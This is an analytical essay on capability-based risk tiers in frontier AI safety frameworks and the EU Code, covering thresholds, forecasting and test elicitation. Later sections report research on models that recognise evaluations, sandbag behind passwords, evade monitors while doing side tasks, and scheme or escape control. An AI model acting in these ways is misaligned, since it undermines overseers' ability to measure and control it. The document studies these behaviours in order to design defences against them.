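Capability-based tiers also give ability more weight than propensity. This makes sense while a system is weak. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a system that could not cause serious harm "even if it attempts to", and for such a system nobody needs to know whether it would try. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) applies the same idea to scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Capability tests inform the chance of an unacceptable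 outcome if the system schemes:

chance of harm from scheming = chance that it schemes × chance of harm if it does

If a system has almost no chance of succeeding at a scheme, the chance that it schemes hardly matters. Once it would probably succeed, further gains in ability change the risk little, but the risk still depends heavily on the chance that it schemes, which might be one in a million or one in a hundred. Propensity therefore matters most in the highest tiers, where a test of ability provides the least information about it.

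Finally, setting a tier only once assumes that defences will not change. Jackson and colleagues reported from their workshop that advanced AI can change the balance between attack and defence and prompt countermeasures that change the value of the original ability. Caputo and colleagues would reassess a released system when a skilled new attacker appears or someone finds a new way around its safeguards, even if the system has not changed. The system's own limits can also change. A developer may argue that a system is harmless because it has no access to money or outside computers, but this argument is less convincing if the system is autonomous enough to obtain them.

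### From computation to capability to risk

Capability lies in the middle of a chain:

training computation → capability → risk

Developers can calculate how much computation a model's training will use before it begins, and they can test the model's capabilities once a version exists. Risk matters most but is the hardest to measure. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls capability thresholds an effective compromise between computation thresholds and risk thresholds.

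Regulators adopted training computation as a proxy partly because they can count it and few companies make the necessary chips. Training computation also predicts how well a model learns from its training data, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains. But the relationship changes as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls about four- or fivefold a year, though its ranges extend from no change to a tenfold fall. At a fivefold rate, a capability that first took 10²⁵ operations would take 4 × 10²³ two years later, far below the EU's fixed threshold.

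Developers can also use computation after training, by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), this might reduce the training needed for a capability from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴, a change that existing legal thresholds do not account for. Developers can also give a small model much of a larger one's performance by training it on the larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) judges computation a poor proxy for the risk from these tools and capability a better one. A threshold based on training computation can therefore miss small models that are dangerous and send large, harmless ones for evaluation.

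*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that capability-based analyses often omit how attackers behave, which targets they choose and the exact path to harm. Test scores are also an imperfect measure of capability and may mix several abilities. Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify risk from capabilities tended to include what was easy to measure, whether or not it was the most important cause of harm.

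If computation affects risk only through capability, computation cannot be a better proxy for risk than capability is, though capability may still be a poor one. In the simplest linear case, the correlation between computation and risk equals the correlation between computation and capability multiplied by the correlation between capability and risk. With invented values of 0.8 and 0.5 for those two, the correlation between computation and risk is only 0.4.

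### Does choosing a capability require a scenario?

In the Oxford order, assessors use capability-based tiers only after scenarios have failed, but they still have to decide which capabilities to test. The method is therefore either unnecessary or relies on unstated scenarios. If assessors know enough about a harm to say that it requires hacking, they seem to have a scenario already and should use it. Without knowing anything about the harm, they can't know what it requires, so they can't argue that a system lacking a particular capability would be unable to cause it.

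Published methods support this objection. Caputo and colleagues want all risk tiers to rest on models that trace causal pathways to harm, which must include the tiers they reserve for harms that nobody can describe in a scenario. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends choosing capability thresholds by identifying plausible ways misuse could cause harm. The inability argument in *Safety Cases* begins with a red team's list of harmful strategies. It also requires the red team to be roughly as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI system, which would probably not be the case if the system were much more capable than its overseers.

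Defenders of capability-based tiers can reply that a rough causal story may be enough to identify what a harm requires, even if nobody knows exactly how the harm would happen. For example, nobody can list every way a system might escape human control, but a lasting escape would probably require it to pursue a goal for a long time without help. Testers can look for that ability without knowing how the system would escape.

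A capability can best stand in for a harm when assessors know the outcome but not every step leading to it. They may not know how a new kind of attack would disable a power grid, for example, but they can still test for abilities that any such attack seems to need. Calling an ability necessary is a claim about every path to the harm, including those nobody has imagined, so a single exception would disprove it. For instance, a system that was poor at working alone might still escape control by persuading people to act for it. A rough story of this kind has less detail than a scenario, but it is harder to support in this respect because a scenario requires only that one path exist.

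If nobody can identify the harm, assessors can instead look at general abilities that could contribute to harm in many unknown ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anterola and colleagues consider it infeasible to model how automated AI research could lead to harm, so they base their proposed threshold on how much a model speeds up AI progress.

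Basing tiers on general abilities such as autonomy makes them less dependent on particular scenarios, but it still requires some idea of harm. People choose autonomy rather than musical skill, for example, because they can imagine an autonomous system evading supervision. General abilities also make systems useful for ordinary work, so strict tiers based on them would restrict many harmless systems. Such tiers would also miss some dangerous systems, since a specialised biological design tool might have little autonomy or generality.

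Anterola and colleagues also defend their cyber threshold by pointing to an observed change in what models can do. No model before 2026 had completed their chosen simulated attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10 trials, and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues argue that this change would justify the threshold even if their dollar estimates were wrong, and that a line between no successes and some is easier to defend than one at a particular success rate. The threshold still depends on a basic idea of harm, because people would choose a simulated network attack as the test only if they believed that real ones do damage.

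The objection therefore shows that capability-based tiers need some account of harm, but not that they need a full scenario. A rough account can justify a low tier for a system that lacks an ability the harm very probably requires, and closer scrutiny when that ability appears. But it cannot show how much ability should put a system in the top tier, since that depends on how many attempts people would make and how severe the harm would be, which nobody could estimate. Anthropic faced a similar gap in its earlier policy. It listed capabilities that might pose serious risks before it knew where to set their thresholds or what safeguards they required, and promised to investigate them and settle those questions in a later version.

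## How is a set of capability tiers built?

To build a set of capability tiers, a developer has to make six decisions:

1. Choose an ability that could lead to severe harm.
2. Describe levels of that ability in words.
3. Pick indicators, meaning tests or other measurements that show which level a model has reached.
4. Set a cut-off on each indicator.
5. Attach safeguards to each level.
6. Leave at least one level above every current system.

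The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, includes enough numbers to illustrate these decisions in cybersecurity. One ability it covers is breaking into a company's network. The written definition puts a model in the "high" tier if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a described attack, such as holding the company to ransom. The first indicator is the model's score on simple hacking puzzles, each with one target and few defences. Meta gives the model ten tries at each puzzle and rates it "moderate or lower" if it scores below 75% in every category. A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional high rating and goes on to harder tests. One example of a cut-off in these tests is completing, at least once in ten tries, a simulated attack on a corporate network without setting off an alarm. Meta will not release a high-tier model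 until safeguards reduce its risk to that of a moderate one. A model in the "critical" tier, which is above high, needs safeguards before Meta develops it any further.

The ten tries make the 75% cut-off easier to reach than it looks. If a model has the same chance *p* of solving any puzzle on each try, and the tries are independent, it reaches the cut-off when

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.75, so *p* ≈ 0.13

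A model that solves a puzzle only 13% of the time therefore goes on to the harder tests. That suits a first screen, which Meta designs to show that a risk is absent, so a false alarm leads only to extra testing. But a percentage means little unless the developer also states how many tries it allowed. Meta also gives no reason for choosing 75% over 60% or 90%.

### Measure 4.1 of the EU Code

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, published in July 2025, commit to most of these steps. Under Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), signatories must define measurable tiers by model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They may add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures to a definition, but these may not replace capabilities.

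The Code names four risks for which such tiers are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers

For any other risk, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

The Code makes risk estimates optional only in the definition of a tier. Elsewhere in it, Samwald and colleagues require signatories to write scenarios for every risk they identify and to estimate its probability and severity, although a word such as "moderate" is enough for an estimate. Signatories therefore have to produce the estimates, scenarios and capability assessments that the Oxford memo ranks. The memo would define a tier by an estimate if one is available, whereas the Code defines it by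 capability and treats the estimate as supporting evidence.

Signatories must also describe the safeguards that each tier would require, apply a safety margin, and forecast when they will pass the highest tier they have reached. The rule about an unreached tier makes them plan for a model more capable than any they have. It doesn't ensure that the tier is well placed, because a developer could comply by setting it just above its latest model, or so high that no model will reach it for years. The main protection against this is a separate duty to justify how the tiers keep risk acceptable.

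### Which abilities get tiers?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists twelve developers with published policies and finds capability thresholds common to them. The policies differ in which abilities they cover. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an ability gets its own thresholds only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

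1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new:** people could not cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
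5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent or repair it once it was under way.

Three areas meet all five: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI places some others in "research categories", including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, its ability to undermine safeguards, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in tests. These categories have no High or Critical levels, so there is no fixed level at which OpenAI must hold a model back. They can still affect decisions. For instance, if OpenAI finds that a model sandbags, it plans to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities.

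The argument for requiring measurability is that a threshold cannot trigger anything if nobody can test for it. However, measurability depends on the state of testing, and a risk may be hard to measure because it is new, which is also when developers know least about how to contain it. The first criterion is even more restrictive for the risks the Oxford memo covers, because a harm that nobody can describe has no identifiable causal path. Meta similarly requires a scenario it can simulate, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives its levels from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. All three companies therefore use capability tiers mostly for harms they can describe, for which the memo would recommend scenario-based tiers.

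A risk that fits such criteria badly can be left out of a policy. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its 2023 policy, but the April 2025 version lists it in neither group. A slow change in public opinion would not easily meet the second or fifth criterion. OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the EU Code and a California law. The framework sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing before it.

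That argument has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on accounts and coordination that only monitoring can detect. But monitoring detects a campaign after it has begun, and a developer cannot monitor a copy of the model running on someone else's computers. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Measure 4.1, which requires measurable capability tiers for manipulation. The document is a public summary, so the full version that OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office may contain such tiers.

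Google does have a manipulation level, which it labels exploratory and expects to revise. It covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the company assessed Gemini 4 Argon against this level in October. Meta has no manipulation tiers and leaves gradual or partly reparable harms to other safety processes. Google's approach seems the best of the three for a poorly understood risk, because outsiders can criticise and improve a rough level that the company tests for.

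### What the levels describe

The three companies also differ in what a model must do to enter a tier.

| | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Abilities that meet five criteria | Foreseeable paths to severe harm | Catastrophic outcomes, then scenarios that lead to them |
| Levels | High and Critical | Critical capability levels, with lower "tracked" levels in two areas | Moderate or lower, high, and critical |
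| What a level describes | What a model can do or help someone do | Usually an ability and the harm it would add | How much a model contributes to a scenario |
| Main consequence | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development | A recommended security level for each critical level, and a review of remaining risk | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards before further development |

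OpenAI's levels come closest to pure descriptions of ability. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without human intervention. The levels differ in who gets help and with what, so testers can tell them apart without estimating how many people would die.

The levels are only loosely connected to harm, however. OpenAI's governance document describes its upper two biology tiers in almost the same words as the older policy, but it defines severe harm as $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths from one incident, while the older policy set the bar at hundreds of billions of dollars or thousands of casualties. One set of levels could suit both definitions only if the same ability makes both amounts of harm possible, and that needs to be argued.

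Google defines its capability levels partly by the harm a model could cause. Its critical level for weapons describes a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". The tracked level below it describes help for the same people that creates a material risk of "significant but not severe harm". The two levels differ only in the harm they describe, so nobody can tell from a test score alone which one a model has reached. Deciding between them requires the kind of risk estimate that capability-based tiers are supposed to avoid.

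Google added the tracked levels in version 3.1, published in April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this was still the latest edition in late September and counts five critical levels and two tracked ones. The second tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it once it understands its circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Google doesn't need to know how the model would do this, so this level is closer than the others to the Oxford memo's last resort.

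Meta's tiers are scenario-based in the memo's terms, because a model's tier depends on how much it could contribute to a described course of events, with its capabilities as evidence. Meta uses a different method for loss of control because it considers many of the possible harms not reasonably foreseeable. It asks which human controls would have to fail first, and concentrates on people's ability to evaluate a model before release and to monitor it in use. Many paths to losing control involve one of these failures, so testers look for model capabilities that would cause them.

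This puts the argument from a missing ability into practice. In one early test, the model has to carry out a main task and a conflicting side task at once. If it does well, it faces a harder version in which it must also identify and evade the monitoring system. Meta adds tests of propensity, with example limits such as a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty. The weakness is that some paths may avoid both failures. Meta describes one, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer step in, but considers it too poorly understood to measure.

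Meta also has a rule for risks it cannot assess. A model can enter the critical tier if it would be the controlling factor in a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned release. This includes cases where the model creates new risks "whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". Uncertainty can therefore move a model up a tier, but only after Meta has linked the model to a scenario.

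A tier's name is a poor guide to how strict it is. Meta's 2025 policy reserved the upper tiers for models that would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and called for stopping development of any critical model. In 2026 Meta lowered the bar to a substantial contribution, so more models qualify, but relaxed the response to "Develop with Mitigations".

### A second threshold after the safeguards

A developer that has attached safeguards to a tier still has to decide whether they are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds that companies use in sequence. The first, an *enabling capability threshold*, is an ordinary capability threshold. The second, an *acceptable development or deployment threshold*, determines whether the developer may proceed once the safeguards are in place. It is based on the model's abilities,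 the expected strength of the safeguards and society's ability to cope.

Meta gives an example of the second kind of threshold for biology. On a set of dangerous requests called BioTIER, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers try to trick it. Under attack, a model that only just passes would therefore give an unsafe answer up to 60% of the time. If each try were independent, someone who made three would get at least one unsafe answer with a probability of

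1 − 0.4³ = 94%

One unsafe answer is far from a working weapon, and Meta may demand more when a model is more capable. But the 40% figure makes sense only with a judgement about how much harm such answers would do.

Some companies leave the safeguards partly open. Google recommends a level of protection against theft for each critical level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends level 2+ for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 for models that speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that automate it. It argues that costlier security is harder to justify for manipulation because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. But Google may wait until a model reaches a critical level before choosing the specific safeguards. OpenAI has no safeguard standard for its Critical levels and promises to halt development until it has one. Google's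 approach lets it use the best methods available at the time, but protects less against motivated reasoning than OpenAI's rule, which is cruder but leaves less room for reinterpretation.

Separate thresholds for capability and risk let a developer keep the capability threshold simple and postpone the harder judgement about risk. For a harm that nobody can estimate or describe, though, the developer can apply only the capability threshold. A fixed response, such as a halt or a release to a few vetted users, is then easier to defend than a claim that the safeguards are sufficient.

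### An illustration: tiers for harmful manipulation

The following example is invented, and a dagger (†) marks each arbitrary choice. Testers recruit 2,000 adults† to choose between two fictional savings plans†, one of them clearly worse. Half first talk to a neutral assistant†, and half to the model under test, which has hidden instructions to promote the worse plan. Everyone chooses a week later†, and the testers then explain the deception. The indicator is the difference between the groups in the percentage who choose the worse plan. If 20% of the first group and 32% of the second choose it, the effect is 12 percentage points. The testers repeat the experiment with a health decision† and a vote on a fictional local issue†.

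| Tier† | Level in words | Cut-off | Safeguards† |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes few people's decisions | Below 5 points† in all three settings | Usage rules and ordinary monitoring |
| 2 | Changes a noticeable share of decisions in at least one setting | 5 points† or more in any setting, but short of Tier 3 | Outside testing before release, limits on bulk accounts, and monitoring for coordinated campaigns |
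| 3 | Changes many decisions in different kinds of setting | 15 points† or more in at least two† settings | Access for vetted users only, protection of the weights against well-resourced thieves, and independent review before wider release |

The test measures the effect on each person but not how many people a campaign would reach, so the Tier 2 safeguards limit bulk accounts. The Tier 3 safeguards protect the weights because a thief could run the model without monitoring.

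The arbitrary choices could change the result. People may hold political beliefs more firmly than opinions about an unfamiliar savings plan, so the effect may not carry over to real elections. Effects would probably be smaller after a month's delay than after a week's. Nobody has shown that limits on bulk accounts offset an effect of 10 points, or that 15 points in two settings is worse than 25 in one. The cut-offs of 5 and 15 are round numbers not tied to any amount of harm.

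Statistics do limit the choice of the lower cut-off. If 20% of one group and 25% of the other choose the worse plan, with 1,000 people in each, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 1,000 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

A measured effect of 5 points could therefore reflect a true effect of about 1 to 9 points. A cut-off of 2 points would be meaningless in a test of this size. Four times as many participants would halve the margin of error.

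Only the experiment could show whether current models fall below Tier 3. If a current model scored 18 points in two settings, Measure 4.1 would require another tier above Tier 3. The developer should add that tier and keep the Tier 3 line at 15 points, because raising the line would remove safeguards from a model that had just shown the ability they were meant to address.

### How many tiers?

A tier is worth adding only if it requires different safeguards and testers can distinguish it from neighbouring tiers. In the manipulation example, a further cut-off at 10 points would create tiers 5 points wide. The margin of error spans more than 7 points, so every result in those tiers would also be compatible with a neighbouring tier. Even with the original cut-offs, only effects between about 9 and 11 points would fall clearly in Tier 2. With 4,000 people in each group, that range would widen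 to about 7 to 13 points.

Too few tiers cause a different problem. With only one threshold, a developer must either set it low and impose expensive safeguards on many fairly harmless models, or set it high and have no formal response until severe harm is possible. Google addresses this with tracked levels, which add lighter measures below the critical level. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists them among the update's main improvements. Google has not yet added tracked levels for cyberattacks or manipulation, so each of those areas still has only one threshold.

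Three tiers are common. OpenAI's two thresholds create three tiers, and Meta also has three levels. This is probably because each tier needs its own response, and developers have three available. They can release a model normally, release it with special safeguards, or hold it back.

### Absolute levels or levels relative to existing tools?

A developer also has to decide what to compare a model with. Suppose last year's model had an effect of 12 points relative to the neutral assistant in all three manipulation experiments, and this year's has an effect of 16. The new model belongs in Tier 3 by that comparison. If the comparison group talked to last year's model instead, the difference would be only 4 points and the new model would fall in Tier 1.

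According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, is clear and consistent, but it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors release similar models with weaker safeguards. Comparing a model with whatever is already available shows what one release adds, but it can hide a cumulative increase in risk, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

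Companies have chosen different baselines. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures misuse against a world without generative AI. Microsoft, according to the Frontier Model Forum, includes open-weight models that anyone can already download in its baseline. Meta uses two baselines. It selects catastrophic outcomes by asking what people could do without general-purpose AI, but defines uplift studies as comparisons with people who may use existing AI models. A model could therefore contribute seriously to an outcome on Meta's list and still show little uplift, because the comparison group had a similar model.

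A fixed baseline is better for assigning a tier, since the tier is meant to describe what a model can do, and that doesn't change when a competitor releases something similar. Comparison with other models matters more when deciding whether to release the model. Google, for example, uses a baseline without generative AI for its misuse levels and considers other public models when it judges the remaining risk. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another company releases a similar model without comparable safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum reports that OpenAI must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, must acknowledge the change publicly, and must still protect its model better than the competitor does. Risk creep remains possible when release is decided, but the tier still records what the model can do.

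Fixed baselines become harder to maintain as AI spreads. Testers cannot easily recreate how people worked in 2021, and Jackson and colleagues' warning about criminals also applies to volunteers, since fewer people work without AI each year. Comparing a model with human experts, as Meta does in its hacking tests, avoids the need for novices who have never used AI. But experts use AI too, so a developer that wants a stable baseline has to record their unaided performance while it still can.

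## How is an AI system assigned to a tier?

A developer assigns a system to a tier several times, because the evidence improves during training and the system can gain abilities after release. In a hypothetical example, a developer sets a threshold of 70 on a 100-point hacking test and forecasts before training that its model will score 40 to 60. The model scores 38 halfway through training and 52 at the end. Six months after release, users connect it to better hacking tools and it scores 63. The model never reaches 70, but the developer has to choose safeguards at each of these points.

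### Which safeguards must be ready, and when

Caputo and colleagues would forecast a model's preliminary tier from the planned computation, the training data and the model's design. Protection against theft has to start when training starts. Other safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, come later, but the forecast gives the developer time to prepare them. The table below combines the memo's stages with safeguards from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the EU Code.

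| Stage | Evidence for the tier | Safeguards due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecast from computation, data and earlier models | Protection of the weights against theft, and a plan for later safeguards |
| During training | Short tests at checkpoints | Stronger security if scores run ahead of the forecast |
| Before use inside the company | Tests of the trained model | Limited permissions, monitoring, and human review of high-stakes decisions |
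| Before release | Full tests, normally including outside testers | Identity checks for users of dangerous abilities, refusal training, filters, and monitoring for misuse |
| After release | Incident reports, and new tests when tools or attackers change | Tighter access, or withdrawal |

Checkpoint scores don't directly predict a model's final ability, but they show whether the forecast was reasonable. Signatories of the Code choose when to run these lighter tests and must justify their choices. METR suggests testing each time effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) doubles, after each phase of post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product), and before the model gets new tools.

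A signatory that materially changes a released model's abilities, for example by giving it more tools or more computation per answer, must complete a new assessment before customers get the change. Samwald and colleagues also require an updated report on a company's most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Outsiders can also make a model more capable by building better software around it. Retesting every old model after each such advance would take too long, so Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping models with similar training and testing one from each group. They acknowledge that nobody has established whether similar models gain equally. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they do, since models with similar training computation can perform very differently after post-training. A developer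 using this shortcut should therefore test whichever model in each group seems likely to gain most.

### How accurate are capability forecasts?

For each risk that has tiers, the Code requires signatories to estimate when they will pass the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. Signatories must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. METR's template calls for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the time remaining.

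Forecasting the ability of one planned model is easier than forecasting a date. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that predicted a model's results on one benchmark from models trained with less computation. The predictions were useful as long as some of those models used at least about a hundredth of the target model's training computation. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a similar experiment during the training of a single small model. Early checkpoints predicted a proxy for the model's reasoning ability after about four times as much computation. During post-training, the forecasts extended to only about twice as much computation, with an average normalised error of 0.038.

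A date also depends on how fast training methods improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that efficiency improves about threefold a year, though rates from twofold to sixfold remain possible. Over two years, better methods could therefore have the same effect as 4 to 36 times as much computation. Outsiders also have little data for checking a company's forecast. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found no public estimate of training computation for 19 of 27 closed systems. Only seven had both such an estimate and a METR time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need.

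Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI models would score on tests. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in 2021 expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 specialists and experienced forecasters for a tournament (*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). It later reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that both groups had underestimated progress on MATH and two other benchmarks.

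More recent forecasts were closer to what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions of 421 people with results at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
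| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest error was on Cybench, the benchmark most relevant to a dangerous ability. The best score was 35% when the survey opened, and forecasters expected it to rise by 27 points, but it rose by 47. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. One such event doesn't show that the 30% forecast was wrong, but it does show why a developer should start preparing for a higher tier before reaching it becomes more likely than not.

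Specialists can also be wrong about what existing models can do. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level when researchers ran the test. Errors can also go the other way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 respondents, most of whom expected AI to help novices in the laboratory more than it did in a trial. Forecasts are useful for deciding what to prepare, but a test result should override them as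 soon as it is available.

### Why a test result is a lower bound

A score shows only the least a model can do, since a failure may come from poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Elicitation is the effort to remove these causes of failure. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some tasks requiring a model to act independently, differences in elicitation affected results much more than differences between model versions.

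OpenAI tries to match what a capable attacker could get from a model. It tests a version that almost never refuses, on the highest settings and with the best supporting software available. Even so, it calls any single round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Code also requires elicitation at least as good as that of the relevant attackers, and suggests that 20 working days is enough time for most evaluations. But attackers may have years, and can use techniques that did not exist when the model was tested.

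Attackers can also try many times and use several models. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) reports that, across 21 models and 16 benchmarks, always picking the best model for each question would have cut errors by 54% compared with the best single model. Also picking the best of repeated answers would have cut them by 82%. These figures assume a judge that always knows which answer is right, so they are an upper limit on what the models could achieve together. An attacker comes closest to that limit where success is easy to check. A hacker soon learns whether an intrusion worked, while someone following instructions for a biological weapon may not find a mistake until much later, if at all.

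Tests also miss things because models' abilities are uneven. Caputo and colleagues warn about "jagged" profiles, in which a model is much better at some tasks than its general level suggests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) shows how common this is by hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest. The typical error was 7.6% for the median model among 84, but 15% or more for about one model in eight. Predicted scores could save a developer many routine tests, but they are a poor basis for assigning a low tier, because the model that needs a higher one may be among the exceptions.

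Finally, a test stops distinguishing between models once they can do nearly all of it. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. Such a test can still show that a model has passed a threshold well within the test's range. For instance, the whole interval is above eight hours, which is the task length in two of METR's example tiers, though those tiers specify hacking and machine-learning tasks. But the test couldn't show that the model was below a threshold of 40 hours.

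### Models that recognise tests or underperform on them

Better instructions and tools may not be enough to measure a model's capabilities accurately if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. It might deliberately underperform, or score higher than its capabilities justify by exploiting artificial features of the task.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They showed each model up to 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether someone would use the answer or grade it. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers scored highest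 in its family. Using the same questions for every model understated recognition by up to 0.08 compared with choosing questions for each model, so measuring even this ability requires good elicitation.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may do so without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models in one experiment had an internal signal separating tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, found that how well a model recognises tests can differ substantially from how much it changes its behaviour in response. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. This is only partly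 reassuring, because models can recognise a test without saying so. One outside evaluator declined to assess whether a model behaved as its developer intended, because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Sandbagging is hard to detect even when testers are looking for it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five versions of an open model. It trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave the three honest ones odd habits to mislead a second team. The second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading the models' answers, varying the instructions and examining internal signals. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two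 right.

Training was much better at restoring performance than at identifying sandbaggers. A single correct demonstration of the test task brought both sandbagging models back to full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, which made detection harder. This is not a problem for assigning a tier, because the tier depends on what the model can do. Testers can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low.

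The method has two limits. Models with a trained-in password may be easier to restore to full performance than models that deliberately underperform without having been trained to. Training on other tasks also did not work, so testers need a correct example of the task in question. They can't get one for a task nobody yet knows how to do, and abilities of that kind matter most when a harm can't be described in advance.

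### How large should the safety margin be?

Since a score may understate ability, and ability may grow before the next test, safeguards should start below the threshold. Caputo and colleagues want this margin to match the measurement error in each field, and to be larger at higher tiers, where mistakes do more harm. Developers should also need stronger evidence to reduce it there. Under the Code, the margin must allow for:

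- changes in the sources of risk, such as improvements after the test
- limits of the assessment, such as weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments
- safeguards that fail or that attackers get around

Neither document gives a formula. A simple method for the first two items is to subtract them from the threshold. Suppose that the hacking test may understate the invented model's ability by up to 10 points, and that the developer expects growth of up to 15 points before the next test:

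70 − 10 − 15 = 45

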